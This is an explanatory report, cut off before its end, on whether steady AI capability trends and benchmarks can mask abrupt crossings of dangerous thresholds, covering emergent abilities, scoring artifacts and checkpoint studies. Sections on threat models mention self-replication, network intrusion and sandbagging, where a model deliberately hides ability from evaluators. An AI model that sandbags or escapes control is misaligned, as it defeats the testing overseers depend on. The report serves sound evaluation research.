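# Whether smooth AI progress can hide sudden crossings of dangerous capability thresholds

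## What smooth trends measure and what a dangerous threshold is

AI capability trends show how the performance of AI systems changes over time or as developers spend more on training. They can measure a model's error during training, its score on a test, or an index that combines many tests. Many of these trends are steady. Researchers disagree about whether the abilities that would matter in an AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over people against their will, improve as steadily.

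Developers and governments would have more warning if dangerous abilities arrived gradually, because weak versions would come first, giving them failed attempts to study and time to improve their safeguards. If an ability arrives within a single model release, the last test before that release may look reassuring. Safety policies that rely on periodic testing assume something close to gradual arrival.

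### Loss, benchmarks and indices

A large language model learns by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training loss is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, −ln(p) is 0 if the model predicted it with certainty, 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%.

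A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to the resources used to build it. A common form is L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), where C is the computing power used for training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to results from smaller models. If a is 0.05, ten times more computing shrinks the removable part by about 11%. The curve is smooth, so it is useful for forecasting the loss of models not yet trained. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that such a law may summarize behavior without giving a complete causal mechanism. The equation also contains no term for any particular task.

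Benchmarks come closer to measuring performance on tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the score is usually a percentage. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes them. The research organization Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years, which is too short for a long trend. An aggregate index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks.

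The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models took the tests of both, because those models' scores show which tests are harder. The fit is the set of numbers that best reproduces all the scores at once.

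Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise over time is a finding, not an assumption of the method. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change.

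A benchmark's slope matters most for how suddenly scores rise. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale. But Epoch AI calculates that a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At the same steady pace, going from 20% to 80% takes about 11 months on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and two and a half years on one like WeirdML.

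The index has limits because it reduces ability to one number, although models differ in what they are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a six-point gap between one model's mathematics and software scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number is a simplification, but defend it because it predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

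*General capability*, an essay on an online forum, argues that equal steps in the index need not be equal steps in ability, because modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the scale. Epoch AI similarly concedes that even if an index is linear, the other things people care about need not be linear in it. These include takeover-relevant abilities.

### From competence to success

In this report, underlying competence is the gradually changing skill that a score is meant to reflect. Nobody observes it directly. A success curve gives the probability that a model completes a particular task at each level of competence. The curve is usually S-shaped, flat where the task is far too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again where the task has become easy.

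Log-odds turn this S into a straight line. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. A 50% chance gives 0, a 5% chance about −2.9 and a 95% chance about +2.9. The ECI equation has the same form, since the log-odds of the expected score equal α(C − D).

Suppose that the log-odds of completing some dangerous task rise by 0.5 every month, with no acceleration at all.

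| Months from the 50% mark | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −18 | −9 | 0.01% |
| −12 | −6 | 0.25% |
| −6 | −3 | 5% |
| −3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +3 | +1.5 | 82% |
| +6 | +3 | 95% |
| +12 | +6 | 99.75% |

The chance of success takes about 12 months to climb from 5% to 95%. In the six months before that, it rises roughly twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, but the increase is hardly visible on a chart with an ordinary percentage axis. Testing would hardly show it either. In the testing summarized in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluators normally ran each task ten times per model. Ten independent attempts would all fail about 60% of the time at a true success rate of 5%, and almost always at 0.25%.

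The monthly rate in the example is fast but not unrealistic. At 14 index points a year, the log-odds on a benchmark like ARC-AGI rise by about a quarter of a unit a month, half the rate in the table. A single task could well have a steeper curve than a whole benchmark, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, which makes its overall score rise more gradually.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

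People use the word for different events, and the remedies differ too.

A jump in competence means that the skill itself leaps or starts to improve much faster. The aggregate data show a mild case after developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several candidate curves on four measures of progress. On three of them, the curve that fit best had a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where training can exploit automatic answer checking, so other skills may not have accelerated as much.

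Aggregate trends can break, and analysts can notice when they do. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months of the change. Their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, and they recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

A success curve can be steep even when competence keeps improving at the same pace, because success on the task goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain over a narrow range of competence. The table above is an example. Watching for a break in the trend does not help here, because there is no break. A measure that detects progress at the bottom of the curve would help, such as many more attempts per task or partial credit for incomplete solutions.

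The last meaning concerns gaps between observations. Outsiders first see a model when a company releases it, and evaluators first see it when they get access. If one release adds 3 units of log-odds, success can go from 18% to 82% between two consecutive models. At 0.5 units a month, that is only six months of ordinary progress. With monthly releases, the success rates would have been 18%, 27%, 38%, 50%, 62%, 73% and 82%. The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. The same 3 units would take a model from 0.25% to 5%, which few people would call sudden.

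According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. In the example, a gap that long covers the whole climb from 5% to 95%. Releases have since become more frequent, and between September 2024 and June 2026 thirteen models set new records in Epoch AI's data, on average one every seven or eight weeks. Over a gap of that length, the largest possible rise in the example is from about 39% to 61%. Frequent releases therefore make this kind of surprise smaller, at least for models that companies release. A quicker run of releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI interpolates between models in one of its checks.

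These events can combine. A harsh scoring rule can also produce an apparent jump by itself, which is what the dispute over emergent abilities is about.

### What counts as a threshold

In this report, a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a specified dangerous outcome becomes feasible or reliable. Developers' safety frameworks define the term similarly and set out what the developer must do when a model reaches a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

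Such definitions describe what a model could do in the world, and no index score translates directly into them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a harmless example. The two models with the highest ECI scores both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees when tested on real tasks from the organization's work.

The abilities at issue here are those an AI system would need to escape or resist human control. AISI tests for several of them:

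- self-replication, where a model copies itself to other computers
- sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test
- autonomous work on software and on AI research itself.

Breaking into defended networks also belongs on the list of dangerous capabilities, because a model may need to do it to copy itself elsewhere. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability, would keep the measured success curve flat after the real one had risen. When it published its report, AISI had seen models sandbag when told to but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

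A system may be able to do a task occasionally long before it can do it reliably. In the worked example, success rates of 5% and 95% are a year apart, and which one counts as the threshold depends on the consequences of failure. A system that gets one chance, and would be detected if it failed, needs a success rate near 95%, but a system that can keep trying needs a much lower one. Suppose a system can make 50 independent attempts and needs only one success. Twelve months before the 50% mark, when each attempt has a 0.25% chance, the chance of at least one success is about 12%. Six months later it is about 91%. Easy retries can therefore make a system dangerous while its success rate on a single attempt still looks negligible.

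### What averaging removes from view

Training loss is an average over many predictions. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model acquires it abruptly, so that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.00045, which is too small a change to see on a chart when the average is around 2.

Benchmarks and indices have a milder version of the problem. In a plain average of 41 benchmarks, a jump from 20% to 80% on one of them raises the average by about 1.5 percentage points. A single benchmark that departs from the general pattern also has limited effect on the ECI, although the ECI is not a plain average. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because results for individual questions were unavailable for many of the tests, so any change on a single question had already been averaged with the others before it reached the index.

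Averaging can even produce a smooth trend from abrupt changes. Suppose a model goes from always failing to always succeeding on each of a thousand tasks, but at a different level of competence for each one. If those levels are evenly spread, the average score rises in a straight line as competence increases, even though performance on every task changed abruptly. The average would rise the same way if performance on all the tasks improved slowly and together, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at scores on individual tasks.

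## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first noticed the pattern in addition problems. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a family of language models that differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The researchers tested arithmetic with few-shot prompting, in which they showed a model a few solved problems followed by a new one and let it continue the text without further training. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered every two-digit addition problem and 80.2% of the three-digit ones.

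This was hard to foresee from the smaller models' results. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, and that the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%. Training loss, meanwhile, fell smoothly with size. The paper compares this contrast to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

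### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. The paper lists dozens of examples from earlier work and the scale at which each ability appeared. It measures training computation in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations of a computer.

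| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Math word problems with written reasoning steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
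| Telling apart the senses of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows how much the scale at which an ability appears depends on method. Training to write out intermediate steps began to help with longer sums in a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that this scale is not a fixed property of the ability. On 14 tasks where the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA performed close to random, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, possibly because of better training data.

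Flat performance on the word-sense test also misled GPT-3's developers. The model did no better than guessing even at full size, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance with the same general kind of architecture and more scale.

Wei and colleagues also raised the objection, later famous, that small improvements can accumulate unseen and then look like a sudden ability if a long answer counts only when every character is right. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where scores were still near random. But they considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks one of a few labels and cannot be partly right.

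### A smooth skill under a harsh score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned that objection into a mathematical model and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that, for a fixed set of model outputs, the choice of scoring rule can create or remove a jump. In this report's terms, many emergent abilities would be metric artifacts.

Their model starts from a loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

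loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since the loss on a token is −ln(p), the probability of the correct token is p = e^(−loss). As the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If getting one token right is independent of getting the others right, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

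For a ten-token answer, such as a ten-digit number with one token per digit, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Wrong tokens expected out of ten | Chance that all ten are right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, and its chance of a perfect answer rises from about one in nine to three in five. Counting mistakes gives L × (1 − p), which is linear in p. Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of this count called token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer.

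Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single letter. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise, so a small shift in probability can turn a 0 into a 1. The Brier score is a smoother alternative. It squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower scores are better.

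Small tests and widely spaced model sizes make the curve look sharper still. At p = 0.50, a model given 100 ten-digit problems would get none right about nine times out of ten, although its true accuracy is above zero. OpenAI offered the public four sizes of GPT-3 at the time, and the third had 6.7 billion parameters while the fourth had 175 billion.

To test the p^L model, Schaeffer and colleagues collected GPT-3 answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they scored the answers by exact match, performance on the longer ones jumped with model size, as others had reported. Rescoring the same answers by edit distance turned the jump into a steady improvement. Testing on many more problems showed that even the small models beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

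The formula can be used in reverse to estimate per-digit accuracy from the figures for three-digit addition, if each answer is treated as three independent digits. An accuracy below 1% means the model gets each digit right less than 22% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model's 8% accuracy corresponds to 43% per digit, and the largest model's 80% corresponds to 93%. Between these two models, size increased thirteenfold and accuracy on whole answers rose tenfold, but per-digit accuracy only a little more than doubled. That is still a large improvement, but its pace would have surprised fewer people.

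Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that mishandles carrying, for example, may get several digits wrong together. When mistakes cluster, perfect answers are more common than p^L predicts, and the curve is less sharp. If a model always gets either every digit right or every digit wrong, accuracy is p, and exact-match scoring adds no sharpness. The formula is a rough guide to the shape of the curve and needs checking on each task.

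They then looked beyond GPT-3. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed signs of emergence on any task. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice score. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice score, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. The 92% figure is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on how often the benchmark's designers chose those two metrics. The LaMDA result is better evidence because it compares scores for the same model on the same tasks.

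The last test was to manufacture emergence where nobody had reported it. Image models usually improve gradually with size, so Schaeffer and colleagues gave them harsher scores:

- Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. Their average error fell smoothly as they grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly. The share of sequences with every character right jumped.
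- An older type of image network did the same with sets of handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but they cannot prove that scoring rules produced every reported jump, and the paper does not claim this. Its limitations section states that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

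### Exact answers and loss thresholds

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that scoring only exact answers as correct may be what matters, even if a smoother score exists. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use to that person.

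Wei also disputes that smoother scores always remove the jump. On one BIG-Bench task, transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain scale, and several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same scale as the strict ones. Another objection is that any curve would look continuous if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepts this in principle, but developers do not train such closely spaced models, and anyone extrapolating from a flat stretch would still fail to predict the climb that follows.

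Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gathered more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and used 12 benchmarks to test copies saved throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Benchmark performance plotted against training loss followed the same curve for models of different sizes. A small model trained for a long time performed like a larger one trained for less time if both had reached the same loss.

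On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, the school math problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues think the split is due to difficulty rather than format, because a reading test that improved smoothly has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU.

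Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with continuous scores, and the threshold remained. The probability the models gave the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the questions. On a test where the four options are correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete certainty has a Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 counts as ability.

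They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues published in 2023 and concluded that only the largest model scored above chance, which would mean that the jump reappears. That conclusion depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

The thresholds are good but narrow evidence that not every emergent ability is a metric artifact. The continuous scores cover only two multiple-choice exams, not the math problems. The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to one training corpus and one way of splitting text into tokens, and Du and colleagues caution that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable.

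Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence by sharpness and unpredictability. In the results of Du and colleagues, the rise in scores past the threshold was unpredictable from earlier results, but it was gradual rather than sharp. Developers who tested often would have had time to notice the rise, but no warning before it began.

### Explaining a jump and predicting one

The 2023 analysis used answers from models of every size, including the largest, but a forecaster has answers only from the smaller models. To predict a jump, they must estimate p, the probability of getting each token right, for an untrained model on a particular task, and then convert it into a success rate. This conversion magnifies errors in p. Someone who expects p to reach 0.85 on a ten-token answer will predict a success rate of about 20%, but if p turns out to be 0.95, the true rate is about 60%.

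Wei accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The three researchers who wrote the mirage paper later helped to explain why such prediction is difficult. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores tracked the computing power used to train them, and repeated the measurement at every step of the calculation that turns raw probabilities into accuracy.

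The calculation begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of science questions, this logarithm correlated strongly with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The next step ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, after which only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score did not restore it, even though that score is continuous.

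The cause was how the model divided probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives 40% to the correct answer on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it gives 20% to each of the others, but fails if it gives the remaining 60% to just one of them. Predicting its answer therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option too. Fluctuations in these probabilities don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy doesn't change in proportion to them.

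So switching to a continuous score removed the jumps in 2023, but did not by itself make performance predictable. Researchers can show afterwards that a smooth quantity underlay a jump, even if they had no practical way to predict it. Later forecasting methods try to predict such jumps in advance.

### From "artifact" to "foreseeable"

Safety was part of the discussion from the beginning. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities absent from small models might appear in large ones and be hard to anticipate. Some people concluded that if emergence was a mirage, this danger was too.

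Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, told readers not to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It quoted Rylan Schaeffer: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The article appeared soon after an open letter that cited unpredictable models with emergent capabilities and called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments.

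The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a more careful version of the argument in a letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. Ng gave the example of a combination lock with ten digits. If the chance of getting each digit right rises gradually, the chance of opening the lock seems to jump, but the number of correct digits rises steadily. Ng expects abilities such as deception to grow gradually too, and is confident that developers will have plenty of time to spot problems as long as they keep monitoring their systems and trying to make them misbehave.

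The paper's result concerns different ways of scoring answers that already exist. To conclude that a dangerous ability would come with advance warning, one must also assume that somebody is measuring the underlying smooth quantity before the ability arrives and knows what level of it makes the whole task feasible.

Partial progress in arithmetic is easy to measure because the examiner knows the right answer and can count the correct digits. In many dangerous tasks, however, an observer sees only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If a model tries to copy itself to another computer and gets nine of ten steps right, there is no copy. Evaluators can give partial credit only if they have already divided the task into steps and found a way to score each one.

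The word "artifact" causes some of the confusion here. An examiner can choose a scoring rule other than exact match, but nobody can change the rule for a real-world task that succeeds only if every part of it does. Wei's point about 15 + 23 therefore applies to harm as well. On such a task, a sharp rise in success is a real change in the outcome, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

In the earlier worked example, log-odds rise by 0.5 a month, so success on a single-step task takes about eight months to go from 0.1% to 5%. If each digit of a ten-digit answer improves at the same steady pace, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1% to 5% in about two months, while accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 74%. An evaluator who checked only whether the whole answer was right would have much less warning than on the single-step task, whereas one who scored each digit would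 already have been following the trend for months.

Some abilities are not being measured at all. Ganguli and colleagues point out that language models accept any input on any subject, so developers may not know about an ability until somebody happens to try the right prompt. A smooth precursor gives no warning of an ability if no one has thought of the task. Gradual progress can also surprise people who aren't following it, as in an example from Ng's letter. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised the public when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, although AI had been improving at Go for many years.

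The 2023 result gives more limited support to the idea that dangerous abilities will come with warning. If abilities appeared with nothing improving beforehand, monitoring could not detect them early. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic did improve measurably beforehand, and they recommend using a continuous metric or a very large test to forecast an ability. Ng's conclusion is reasonable for dangers that developers have identified and broken down into measurable parts, a condition that the Stanford article dropped.

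Evidence that some emergent abilities are real also does not mean that dangerous ones will arrive without notice. Du and colleagues found that performance rose gradually past the thresholds, and that the thresholds for all four benchmarks occurred at about the same loss. That regularity might help forecasters.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The question remains unsettled. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still refers readers to a list of 137 claimed emergent abilities, but treats the choice of metric as a possible explanation for at least part of the pattern. A textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition of emergent abilities and notes that others dispute how suddenly they appear.

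Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. In his view, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the whole network and nobody can derive it from the behavior of single artificial neurons, just as many properties in physics and biology belong only to whole systems. That may be right, but an ability could be emergent in this sense and still improve slowly and visibly, so this definition has little bearing on how much warning people get.

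*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. Researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Much of that evidence comes from comparing versions of a single model at different points in its training, rather than models of different sizes.

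Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to tell which changes in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism. They also report that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside models is retrospective. Researchers found the signs after training had finished, by working backwards from abilities they already knew had appeared.

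## Sudden learning inside training runs with smooth loss

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Testing the checkpoints in order shows when the model acquired an ability and how quickly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text.

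### Jumps at different points in different runs

In one test, the model saw a string of tokens ending in 9, then the same string without its last token, and had to predict the 9. In runs that learned to do this, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although runs of the same size could learn it at quite different times.

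After the first thousand training steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2.1 billion tokens or 0.7% of a run. "Abrupt" here therefore means within 0.7% of training. In a 100-day run, the same spacing would be about 17 hours, so a developer who tested every checkpoint could date the jump to within a day.

The probability of the correct token is a continuous score, so these jumps are not the kind of artifact that exact-match scoring produces. But early progress at very low probabilities hardly shows on an ordinary chart, so better evidence of a real change comes from inside the models.

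### Learning where to look

A transformer predicts the next token by combining information from earlier tokens. It does this with components called attention heads, each of which gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. These weights are the head's attention pattern. A head that has learned nothing useful spreads its weight almost evenly, but training can concentrate nearly all of it on a single token. Patterns that concentrate on a few tokens are called sparse.

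Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before a jump with the first one after it. On the copying task, two attention heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it sharply, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. The model needed both heads for the task.

They then tested whether these patterns caused the jump, using a method called patching:

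1. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and recorded the later one's attention patterns.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint again with one head's pattern replaced by the later version, leaving its parameters unchanged, and repeated this for every head.
3. They ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token, leaving out heads that had merely shifted their weight to the first token of the prompt.
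4. They replaced the patterns of up to 16 top-ranked heads at once.

The last step recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the earlier model could already do most of the rest of the task and mainly lacked information about where to look. This result may somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Replacing more heads helped more, so the ability depended on several heads together.

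The same thing happened on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. On the last task, one attention head put much of its weight on the wrong name, "John", before the jump and most of it on the correct name, "Mary", afterward.

Even within one run, performance on the copying task jumped at different times for different prompts, so Baherwani and colleagues studied single prompts. A test that averaged over hundreds of prompts would show a more gradual rise, even for an ability this simple.

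To find out why the patterns are slow to appear, they trained models on artificial data where the right pattern is known. In one task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighboring cells in the row before. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows and the same kind of rule, it stayed flat for longer and then dropped, and with 512 cells it was still flat after 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the heads' attention towards the right cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

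So a model can learn an ability abruptly rather than gradually just because the relevant information is harder to find. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). The time it needed to form one copying mechanism grew with the square of the length of its input. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, which would help explain why larger models, with more heads, tend to succeed sooner.

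### Two clusters of outcomes

Differences between seeds also affect charts of performance against model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition and counting, using 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

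The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the results split into a low cluster and a high cluster, and the share of runs in the high cluster grew with model size. Researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the results. The line looks smooth if neighboring points happen to come from the same cluster, and jumps if they come from different ones. On the counting task, two sets of runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds gave an abrupt curve (seed 93) and an almost straight one (seed 205).

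Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five successive sizes. The chance of success rises steadily, but a developer with one run of each size could easily see three failures followed by two successes. The developer could not tell from a failure at the smallest size that one run in ten succeeds there. In the addition experiments, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy did rise gradually with size, while the most common result jumped. The one real break was between two layers and three, where success suddenly became possible. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the minimum capacity for the task.

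Training a large model from scratch dozens of times costs too much, so they imitated it with Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the version that has 0.5 billion parameters:

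| MMLU share of the training text | Accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around or above 25% in all runs |

A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or more with only 10% of MMLU text, but guessing also scores 25%. Models in the low cluster failed to produce any valid multiple-choice answers, so most of the gap between the clusters comes from the answer format, not knowledge. Resetting two parts of a finished model is also a weaker test than training many models independently.

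The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy, and for some weak models, clusters were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. The overall training losses of the 80 runs, however, followed a smooth distribution with a single peak, so a model's training loss was little help in predicting which cluster it would fall into.

The Pythia runs with different seeds suggest that this variation should not be exaggerated. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which contributed most of these runs, found that average benchmark accuracy barely depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss spiked suddenly. The models agreed less on individual questions. At the end of training, those that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5 for agreement, on a scale where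 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn in discrete pieces called quanta, each a fact or basic skill that a model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

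Suppose the k-th most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. Learning a skill lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. After a model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is approximately

L(n) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

This has the same form as a scaling law. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the loss falls as a power of that size.

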